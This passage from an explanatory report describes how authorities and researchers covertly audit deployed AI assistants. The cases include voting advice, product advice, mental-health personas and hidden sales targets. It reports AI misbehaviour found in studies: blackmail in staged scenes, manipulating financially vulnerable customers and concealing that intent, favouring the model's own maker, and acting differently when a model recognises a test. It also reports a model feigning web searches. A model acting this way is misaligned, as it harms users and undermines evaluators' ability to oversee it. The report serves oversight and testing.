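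The researchers first generated many similar scenes and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved properly, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

Training the model on scenes like those in the test did not improve its results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. An inspector who reran only the original scenes would have missed this and concluded that Anthropic had almost solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because "they reduce our ability to detect misalignment" (conduct that conflicts with what the developers intended) without reducing misalignment much in general.

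Another kind of training did carry over. It used examples in which the AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the AI had nothing to gain. Training on these examples matched the best result on the scenes with one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour in the wider audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the misbehaviour rate on the scenes was 19%.

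Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenes like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenes like the test. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

This evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, and blackmail in a staged scene is very different from bad consumer advice. Kutasov and colleagues also think that training directly on the problem is sensible when the fault is narrow. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for returning headphones, the deployer should just correct the deadline. Training this way is riskier when the fault is broad. An assistant that recommends investments without asking about debts might learn to ask about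 credit cards, because the authority's test customer had one, but still ignore car loans.

### Questions the provider has not seen

An authority can detect a repair that fixes little beyond the questions the provider has seen by holding some questions back. It could write a large set, divide it at random into two halves, test the service on both, and then show the provider only the first half, with the failures. Suppose the service gives bad answers 20% of the time on each half. If the rates after the repair are 2% on the first half and 4% on the second, the provider has probably dealt with most of the cause. If they are 2% and 18%, it has fixed little beyond the questions it saw. Each half needs many different questions, because asking one question a thousand times measures only how the service handles that question.

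An authority can keep its test questions secret and still treat those it checks fairly, as long as the rule is public. The Swedish municipalities reminded every retailer of the age limit and announced the checks, but cashiers did not know which customer was the tester. For an AI service, the authority could announce that an assistant must ask about debts before recommending an investment, but keep secret the stories its test customers will use.

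Secret questions become less useful as providers learn them. A provider facing a penalty will normally want to see the evidence, and it can train on any question it sees. Its servers also receive every question a tester asks, so a provider that identifies the testers' accounts can collect the undisclosed questions too. The authority therefore has to keep writing new questions. It should also repeat some old ones that it has never disclosed, because otherwise it can't compare one year with the next. GPEN had this problem when it changed its questionnaire between 2015 and 2025.

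The date of the next check should also be hard to guess, as in the Chilean markets. AI needs more than randomly timed checks, because a new model version can unintentionally bring back an old fault. An authority could add a check soon after each major release, when the provider may not yet know that an old fault has returned.

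## Covert tests of AI assistants in public use

A few regulators, and many more researchers and campaign groups, already test AI assistants by posing as customers. They usually use software to send the messages. Some of these tests resemble mystery shopping because the tester uses the same website as the public, while others send prompts to the model through the developer interface.

### Invented voters

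Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat as voting advisers. It compared the four chatbots with two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which have voters answer roughly 30 policy questions and then show them which parties they agree with most.

The authority explains its method in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It used statements from the two guides to build voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It then asked each chatbot for the top three parties for each profile and checked whether the advice fitted the party the profile was based on. Although voting is a matter of opinion, each profile had a right answer, since a chatbot given the Christian Democrats' own positions should suggest the Christian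 Democrats.

Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 for each party in parliament. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so the second figure would mean 3,000 profiles in total. Both figures could be right if the authority built 1,500 profiles from each guide.

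The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%, according to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025). Four parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

The 56% can include correct answers, because one of those two parties was the right choice for some profiles. If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, a perfect adviser would have put PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first 13% of the time (2 ÷ 15). On that assumption, the chatbots wrongly put one of the two parties first in at least 43% of all answers, and the worst chatbot did so in at least 67%.

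Some of these mistakes are small, since two left-wing parties may agree on most of the statements, and the correct party may have come second or third on the chatbot's list. The test also gave small parties as many voters as large ones, so the error rate among real users could be lower. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a survey in which only about one in ten Dutch people said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, though the share was 17.2% among those aged 18 to 34.

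Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick a party on the correct side of politics that "seems like a safe choice". This would explain why small parties rarely came first. It fits less well with how surprisingly often the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with relatively little media coverage. The authority could not settle the matter because it saw only the chatbots' answers.

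The test prompted the Dutch interior ministry to begin talks with the large chatbot providers, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). The authority had found that the measures providers said they had taken against giving voting advice often did not work. It ran a second test before the municipal elections of March 2026.

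By then, local journalists had reported that keus.nl, a voting guide that used Anthropic's Claude, showed voters parties that did not exist. Its maker took it offline. A test of the four big chatbots would not have found this fault, because it was in a small deployer's service. The minister also told parliament that answers from such systems remain unreliable even under very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

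### How, when and where to vote

Answers about voting procedure are easier to grade than voting advice because they can be checked against an official answer. In the United States, the official answer varies by state and often by county, and it can change with each election. For the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions and collected nearly 1,000 responses. According to the center, the services directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

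CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that follow-up tests in three states in 2026 found no factual errors, but that ChatGPT's lists of candidates were incomplete 88.9% of the time. That is eight in nine, rounded, so the figure may come from a small number of tests. An incomplete list can mislead a voter even if everything on it is true, so testers have to decide beforehand whether an omission counts as a failure.

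Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found much worse results in the same year when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

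The two tests' results are compatible because the tests covered different questions and marked the answers differently. Forum AI's 90% counts answers that fail on any of three standards, so it is bound to be higher than the share with factual errors. Longer answers are more likely to contain a factual error because each extra fact is another chance of one, just as each extra question is in a sweep. A provider could therefore improve its score by giving shorter answers, which might leave voters knowing less.

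Neither test measures how many voters received wrong information. According to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), recent surveys show that only a small proportion of American voters knowingly use chatbots for information about politics. But people may also read AI text in a search page or a social media fact-check without asking for it.

### Which phone to buy, asked three times

Testers can check whether an assistant gives the same product advice twice, even though such advice has no official answer. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, using 117 questions that real people had typed into chatbots, with the original spelling. They sent each question three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to both companies' developer interfaces, and to Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview, a short AI-written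 answer, above its results.

The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five products that share two contain eight different products, so their overlap is 25%. The researchers used the same measure to compare the websites that each answer displayed as sources.

| | ChatGPT website | Gemini website | AI Overviews |
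|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in products when the question was repeated | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Overlap in source websites when the question was repeated | 26% | 30% | 46% |
| Answers with a first-person recommendation, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |

ChatGPT's 18% overlap would mean that two lists of five products share only one or two products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the comparison counted different names for the same phone as different phones. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews.

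A single answer therefore can't support a claim that ChatGPT favours a brand, and three answers are not much better. A phone that appears in one out of five answers has a 49% chance of appearing in at least one of three (1 − 0.8³). A regulator who suspects that hidden sales instructions favour a brand would need to ask many more times and compare the answers with those the assistant gives without such instructions.

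The style of the advice varied less than its content. Whether ChatGPT gave a first-person recommendation varied between repetitions for only 21% of questions, and the gap between ChatGPT's and Gemini's rates of such recommendations (79% and 7%) is far too large to be due to chance. This difference matters for consumer protection because people may give more weight to a personal recommendation than to a list of options. Three repetitions were enough to measure it across 117 questions, but not to establish which phone ChatGPT would usually recommend for any one question.

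The results cover a limited range of questions. The researchers took the questions from collections of chats whose users were unusually interested in technology, and left out requests that were very specific or mentioned a place. The assistants might be more consistent when a user gives a budget and a list of requirements.

### The website and the developer interface

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also tested whether the developer interface, or API, can substitute for the website. After they captured an answer from the ChatGPT or Gemini website, their software sent the same question to that company's API, typically within a fifth of a second. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12% of their source websites, and Gemini's shared 15%. In 61% of the ChatGPT pairs, the two answers had no source websites in common.

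Part of this gap is ordinary variation. Two answers from the ChatGPT website shared only 26% of their sources, so a perfect substitute for the website would also have scored about 26%. The API scored 12%, even though its answers came moments after the website's, while the website's own repetitions were usually hours apart. For Gemini, the API scored 15%, compared with 30% for two answers from the website. The website and API therefore do differ, but by less than a comparison of 12% with 100% would imply.

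ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers more often than its website did, while the website cited technology magazines more often. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube. A tester who studied only the APIs would misjudge which kinds of sources consumers see.

The researchers could not establish why the sources differed between the websites and the APIs. ChatGPT's website does not show logged-out visitors which model they are using. When the researchers asked, it named the model they had chosen for the API, but a model's statement about its own version is weak evidence. Gemini's website did display its default model, and the researchers used the same one in the API, yet the sources still differed. Search settings or the website's system prompt could be responsible. The researchers compared only sources, not the products recommended, so the audit did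 not measure how often the API recommends a different phone.

The API can still provide information that users can't see. OpenAI's API reported every page that its search had returned, about 37 per answer, whereas a person reading the answer sees only the three or so that are cited. An authority could use the API to look for problems cheaply and then confirm them on the website before accusing anyone. A clean result from the API is less useful, because the fault may exist only in the product that customers use.

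### An AI plays the user

Testing how an assistant treats an unwell user over the course of a conversation takes more than a single question. Human testers could hold such conversations, but the work is slow and upsetting, and each tester would do it differently. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to play the user instead.

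Each of the 30 personas combined one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. The intents included wanting agreement with a harmful belief, wanting help with a risky plan, and relying on the chatbot for emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each persona three times with each of nine models from five companies, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

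Scores were worst for personas with psychosis or mania and generally best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores also rose as conversations went on. The researchers think the greatest risk comes from behaviour that would help most people. For example, enthusiasm for a bold plan may encourage a nervous student but harm someone in a manic episode who has stopped sleeping.

xAI's Grok 4 had the worst scores and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best, which raises an obvious objection, since Claude models had played the users and marked the answers. The researchers therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Its average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, but this was still better than the 3.02 of the next best model in the original test. The ranking at the top probably survives, though the others would need the same second test for a fair comparison. The rise also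 shows how much a score can depend on the tester and the grader.

The researchers checked the AI grader against 27 clinicians, who rated 488 exchanges. The correlation between the grader and a single clinician was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is modest, but higher than the 0.41 correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchanges. The grader seems to be about as good as one clinician at this task, but a single clinician is not very reliable, so averages over many conversations are easier to trust than the score of any single reply.

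Clinicians judged that 44% of the exchanges with invented users read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and 1% were clearly artificial. No answer from the target models indicated that the model had detected a test, though a model might detect one without this appearing in its answers.

These personas had instructions to seek out a failure, whereas ordinary mystery shoppers try not to provoke mistakes. Weilnhammer and colleagues had the AI user plan messages that fitted the persona and were likely to produce an unsafe reply, and it could end the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. The scores therefore measure how the models respond to a user who is trying to make them fail. To estimate what a typical vulnerable person experiences, the researchers would need a second set of personas that only wanted to talk.

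### Pretending to be a child

Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults use accounts registered to children to test companion chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personalities. In September 2025 the groups reported 669 harmful interactions, including sexual ones, in 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters, or about one every four and a half minutes.

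This is strong evidence that a child could encounter such material on the service, but weak evidence of how often children did, because the groups chose the characters and steered the conversations. Other testers with other characters could have produced a very different count. Adult testers may also fail to write like thirteen-year-olds, which can distort the result in either direction, especially on services that estimate a user's age from the conversation.

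Character.AI has since barred under-18s from open-ended chats. A tester repeating the exercise would first have to check whether a child can get past the new barrier, as GPEN's sweepers did with other apps, and then test what the characters say. Publishing a single figure for both tests would hide whether the age check or the chatbot had failed.

### One detail changed

For comparison, the researchers in the mental-health audit also had the AI user play a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents, and the models' replies were much less worrying. This suggests that the persona's vulnerability affected the replies, and not only the request. But the AI user improvised its messages, so the conversations also differed in many other ways.

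A matched-pair test can be stricter, because the tester can change one detail about the user and keep the rest of the message the same. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this by adding short invented user biographies before factual questions, varying the user's education, country and command of English. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, refused to answer nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated user who spoke English as a second language, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

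Because the questions were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the biographies differed in both education and language, so it's unclear from the figures alone which mattered more. A tester can separate the two by adding biographies of an educated second-language speaker and a less educated native speaker. Real people rarely introduce themselves with a biography, but reveal their background through spelling, vocabulary and passing remarks. A test that uses these cues is more realistic, but it makes it harder to know which cue the model responded to.

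Memory makes matched tests even harder. Some assistants store facts from earlier chats and use them later, so someone who mentioned a disability in March may get different job advice in June. A tester can simulate this with two accounts whose histories differ by one remark. However, the assistant's replies vary, and the two accounts may store different things even if the tester sends them identical messages. After a few weeks, the accounts differ in more than the trait being tested.

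The remedy is to use many accounts for each trait, which takes more resources than it seems. Suppose a tester runs 20 accounts and holds 50 conversations on each, 1,000 in all. Conversations on one account resemble each other because they share its history. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 1,000 conversations provide only as much information as about 170 independent ones. The formula for this equivalent number is *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the total, *m* the number per account and *r* the correlation. Adding accounts therefore improves the estimate much more than adding conversations to existing ones.

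### What software makes easier, and harder

Software can test an AI assistant far more often than mystery shoppers can visit a bank, although the provider's terms of service may forbid automated testing. Fortune (2025) reports that during the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day. They collected more than 16 million answers. Their software could repeat each question word for word and save every answer, which a mystery shopper with a questionnaire could not do.

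Daily repetition also helps detect silent version changes. If a provider replaces a model during a test, the result is an average of two products. Suppose a service gives bad answers 2% of the time on Monday and Tuesday, and a new version raises the rate to 10% from Wednesday to Friday. A tester who spreads the questions evenly over the five days will report 6.8%, which is not the rate of either version. Asking a few fixed questions many times every day could reveal the change.

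Question order matters for the same reason. A tester who finishes with one assistant before starting on the next, or asks all the medical questions first, can mistake a version change for a difference between companies or subjects. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues shuffled their questions before each of the three rounds, which spreads the effect of any version change across companies and subjects.

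Testers also need to control for location, because a script running in a data centre may get different search results, and therefore different advice, than a customer at home would. The same researchers sent their website requests through household internet connections in the Netherlands and set the browser to Amsterdam time. They could also give OpenAI's API an approximate location, but Gemini's API had no such setting. They started every conversation in a fresh, logged-out browser. This makes the answers comparable, but it only tests what a new user would see, and a long-standing customer may get different answers.

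No team of people can read 16 million answers, so an AI usually grades them. Even a good grader can give a misleading estimate of a low failure rate. Suppose an assistant's true failure rate is 2%, and the grader misses one bad answer in ten and marks 3% of the good ones as bad. The measured failure rate will be 4.7% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03), more than double the true rate, and most of the answers marked as bad will be good.

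A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. The true rate is the reported rate minus the share of good answers wrongly failed, divided by one minus the sum of both error rates. Here that is (0.047 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03 − 0.1), or about 2%. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a random sample of the answers the grader passed as well as those it failed. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues built their collection of questions, for example, they used an AI filter to find requests for shopping advice. People confirmed 89% of those it selected, but nobody checked the ones it rejected, so the researchers could not estimate how many it had missed.

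### A record that others can repeat

A provider that disputes a result will want to know exactly what the tester did, and another authority may want to repeat the test a year later. Both need more than a list of questions and scores.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date and time of every message | The provider may have changed the model during or after the test |
| Website, app or API, with any version or model name on display | Each can give different answers |
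| Account type, stated age, memory settings and earlier conversations | The assistant may adapt to any of them |
| Location and language settings | Search results and local rules differ |
| Every message exactly as sent, including spelling mistakes | A small change in wording can change the answer |
| The whole screen, with sources, warnings and adverts | The customer sees these as well as the text |
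| Every attempt, including refusals and errors | Leaving some out changes the failure rate |
| Marking rules, the AI grader's version and instructions, and the human checks | A different grader may give a different score |

Failed attempts can easily go unreported. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made 1,755 requests and got 1,536 responses. Nearly all the missing responses were from Google searches for which they could recover no AI Overview. They recovered one for only 38% of Google searches. They report this and limit their claims to searches where an overview appeared. Had they left out the failed attempts, a reader might have assumed that every shopper who used Google received AI advice.

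Anyone who repeats a test should expect the assistant's wording to differ, and should compare failure rates. If an assistant failed in 40 of 400 separate conversations the first time (10%) and in 64 of 400 the second (16%), the margin of error for the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap. The tester can then check the record to see whether the accounts, location, messages and marking were the same. If they were, the most likely cause is a change to the service, and the authority can ask the provider what it changed between the two dates.

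## Laboratory experiments on what an outside tester can miss

Even a carefully recorded test can miss a fault if the assistant steers a customer towards a product in words that read like ordinary advice, or behaves better because the request looks like a test. Laboratory experiments help to show how likely a tester is to miss a fault, because the researchers set up the fault themselves and know what the tester should have found.

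### A sales target the customer never sees

In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an airline customer asks a chatbot whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. With no sales target, the chatbot recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt instructing it to promote the voucher, it argued for the voucher, beginning "Considering how tight things are right now".

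The experiment used 15 models from five families and 540 invented scenarios. The researchers first asked each model 20 times, without giving it a sales target, to choose between two options, and kept only the scenarios in which it clearly preferred one. They then made the other option the target, so that a rise in recommendations for it would come from the instruction to sell it. Each customer mentioned a difficulty, such as anxiety or lack of money, or said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue.

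When given a plainly worded target, the nine open models, which anyone can download, pushed the target option in 54% of replies, compared with 14% without a target. The three Gemini models pushed it in about 87% to 91% of replies, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in about 2% or less.

Jiang and colleagues called a reply exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to accept the option, decide at once or stop asking other people. In the open models, the sales target raised the share of exploitative replies by 10 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who said money was no issue. The difference was 7 points for anxious customers. The difference was reversed in GPT-5.4 mini, which advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

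### What an auditor can tell from the conversation

An outside auditor sees the conversation but not the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues trained software detectors on replies from the open models and tested them on new scenarios, including replies from GPT and Gemini models that were not used in training. Half the replies in each test were the kind the detector was meant to identify, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

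| What the detector had to decide | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether a reply exploits the customer's situation to push an option | 86–90% |
| Whether a push exploits the situation or is ordinary sales talk | 79% from the reply alone, 83% with the customer's message |
| Whether a push comes from a hidden sales target or from the model's own preference | 76–83% |

General-purpose AI models without this training were much worse at telling exploitation from sales talk, averaging 62% at best. An authority that simply asked a chatbot to mark its transcripts would therefore miss a lot.

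In real use, far fewer than half of all replies will be exploitative. In a more natural mixture, where 9.1% were, the best detector found 67% of the exploitative replies, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. In 1,000 such replies, it would catch 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and raise about 32 false alarms. If only 1% were exploitative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about seven of the ten exploitative replies in 1,000 and raise about 35 false alarms, so about five in six flags would be wrong. The detector is good enough for choosing which conversations people should read, but not for accusing a company.

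The detector worked worst for the customers who most need protection, those short of money. When the open models exploited a customer's lack of money, it missed 29% of the cases, compared with 10% when the customer had said money was not an issue. For the GPT and Gemini models, it missed 30% when the customer was short of money and 3% when money was not an issue. A sympathetic reply also mentions the customer's money worries, so it shares many words with a reply that exploits them.

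The detector also did worse on kinds of difficulty absent from its training, and real customers have many more kinds than the four in the experiment. Its ranking score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen exploitative reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored 73% when trained on three kinds of difficulty and tested on a fourth, compared with 84% when its training covered all four.

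Tracing a push to the deployer became almost impossible when the system prompt told the assistant to hide its target and write like a neutral adviser. The detector's ranking score fell to 61% on the open models and 53% on the other models. Two people who tried the same task on 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding examples of hidden targets to the detector's training raised its score on the other models from 53% to 84%, but a deployer could still hide its target in a style the detector had not seen.

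The detectors still identified these replies as exploitative. A regulator could establish from the conversation that the advice was manipulative, then use its legal powers to demand the system prompt and find out why. The experiment used single replies and choices between two options, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would perform on long conversations, or how many customers would take the advice.

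### Shoppers who do not notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", though no sponsor had paid. Afterwards, they asked readers whether the service had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score is the average, across readers, of the share of named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had noticed nothing.

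| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

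The labels reduced sponsored choices by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance. A sweep that checked only for labels could pass a chatbot that still changed many people's choices. Complaints would not reveal much either, since only 15% of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot hid its intent.

How much harm this did is debatable. The books were free, and most readers who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still preferred it after learning about the sponsorship. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that faced persuasion. People might react more strongly if the product were a loan or an insurance policy.

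A single mystery shopper who chose a sponsored book would have learned very little. Readers chose one 41% of the time under hidden persuasion, but they would have chosen one about 20% of the time with no promotion, so about half of those sponsored choices would probably have happened anyway. With about 35 shoppers, an authority would have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart, but it would have to know which products were sponsored. It would also need a different baseline if sponsors tended to be popular brands, because the 20% figure depends on the researchers having picked the sponsored books at random.

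### Comparing answers that should match

A recommendation to take the voucher could be honest advice. It becomes suspicious when the assistant recommends the refund to an otherwise identical customer, or when the advice changes with something irrelevant.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, using prompts in which the user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Only the company's name changed between prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. Either answer alone would have looked reasonable. GPT models showed no bias towards their maker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

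No system prompt had told Claude to favour Anthropic. The researchers attribute the difference to values the model acquired in training, though they acknowledge that this inference is uncertain. A regulator that found a similar gap between two products would have good evidence of bias but would still need to find out whether anyone had paid for the bias.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applied the idea to travel agents that earn different commissions on different hotels and flights. A model playing a traveller evaluated the same trip twice, once after a sales message from an AI that took commission into account and once after a plain factual description. It rated the trip's fit, the message's trustworthiness, and the booking's risk and urgency. A fixed formula then turned the ratings into a yes or no.

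Across 143 pairs, the sales message produced 11 more acceptances than the factual description, a rise of 7.7 percentage points. With a different model as the traveller it produced five more, or 3.5 points, and a longer run of 270 pairs gave 3.0 points. No real travellers took part, and the figures depend heavily on the set-up. Liu picked borderline cases, where a small push could change the answer, and the formula limited how far a message could raise the trip's apparent value. With other limits, the effect reached 10.5 points. The factual description contained no sales language, so lively writing may explain part of the gap.

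A company could run Liu's test on its own travel agent before launch. An outside tester can't switch off the commission but can vary the customer and the product. Suppose an insurer's chatbot recommends the premium policy to 40% of personas who say money is no issue and 55% of those who say money is tight. With 200 conversations per group, the margin of error is just under ten points, so the 15-point gap is probably real. It is also hard to defend as good advice. If a rival insurer's chatbot runs on the same model and shows no such gap, the first insurer's instructions are a more likely cause than the model.

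The tester could also describe two hotels with the same price, location and rating, then swap their names. A consistent preference for one name would suggest bias, although a well-known chain might deserve some of that preference. Comparing personas also has limits, because it misses steering that affects everyone equally, such as when a chatbot recommends the premium policy to every customer. To detect that, the authority needs an independent judgment of what the chatbot should have told each customer.

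### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

Comparing laboratory and road emissions also exposed Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had passed the official laboratory test with software that reduced their emissions during it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in normal driving. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) described the results for three diesel vehicles, which carried portable measuring equipment along set routes chosen to represent different driving conditions.

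On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). High road emissions do not prove cheating, because hills and traffic also raise them. But two of the three vehicles in the study were also tested in a laboratory run by California's air regulator, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, so investigators could compare each vehicle's emissions in both settings.

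Europe introduced an on-road test in 2017. ICCT later analysed tests of European diesel cars built before then and found suspicious nitrogen oxide levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. It took this as a sign that the cars probably contained prohibited devices.

Volkswagen had software written to detect emissions tests. An AI company could also design for a test, for example by training a model on the authority's questions. But a model may behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, because its training included many test-like tasks and descriptions of AI testing. Customers are equally unprotected in both cases, but the difference affects what penalty is fair and where a regulator should look for evidence. A company that designed for the test will probably have left evidence in its files, while an unintended reaction may appear only in the model's behaviour.

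### Can models tell a test from ordinary use?

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model got a ranking score of 83%, while people got 92%. On transcripts of AI agents at work, the best model got 95%.

Newer models do better. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 more recent transcripts, and the models scored from 76% to 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. The researchers did not test people on the new transcripts, so comparing the 89% with the earlier human score of 92% doesn't show whether people or models are better now.

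The scores also depend on how the researchers ran the test. Six of the 12 models took part in a check on this, and all six found real conversations more lifelike when Claude had written the replies than when other models had. Which model had written the replies explained 11% of the variation in the judgements. Li and colleagues also asked each model directly whether it was looking at a test, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted.

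### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which can make a service look better or worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), named after people's tendency to act differently when observed, found that a model might refuse a harmful request because it recognised a safety test, or comply because it thought the task was hypothetical.

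*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. In one, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often the model took covert actions. In another, on open models, such edits had at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, likewise reports that how well a model detects tests can diverge substantially from how much its behaviour changes during them. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to check whether a model behaves differently when tested, but it doesn't establish that it does.

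Researchers often judge whether a model has recognized a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but these remarks are an unreliable guide. According to figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who counted only the remarks would have concluded that recognition had become rarer.

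Looking inside the model has not solved the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it took a request for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of tool they used to read the model's internal activity could reliably predict when the sign would appear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal that separated tests from real use in six open models, but it correlated only weakly with what the models wrote (0.19 at most).

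A mystery shopper using a consumer app cannot see the model's internal activity and usually cannot see its full reasoning. Even testers who can see the reasoning may have to stop an assessment if the model shows signs of recognizing the test. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's conduct because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

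### Making a test resemble ordinary use

Tests built from real people's messages have so far been the hardest for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described how OpenAI removes identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether various transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of six kinds of conventional test as tests, but only 5.12% of the replayed conversations, about the same as the 5.38% for untouched real conversations.

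Replaying conversations also helped OpenAI predict misconduct after release. When the rate of a problem later changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Replay was much less reliable at predicting exact rates. In the worst case, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and did so 21 times as often as predicted.

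An authority without access to company records could use conversations that people have agreed to publish. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions for three recent models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for problems linked to AI agents as for other problems, probably because the old chats contain little agent work. Both studies come from OpenAI and mostly concern its own models, so the method might work less well for other companies' models.

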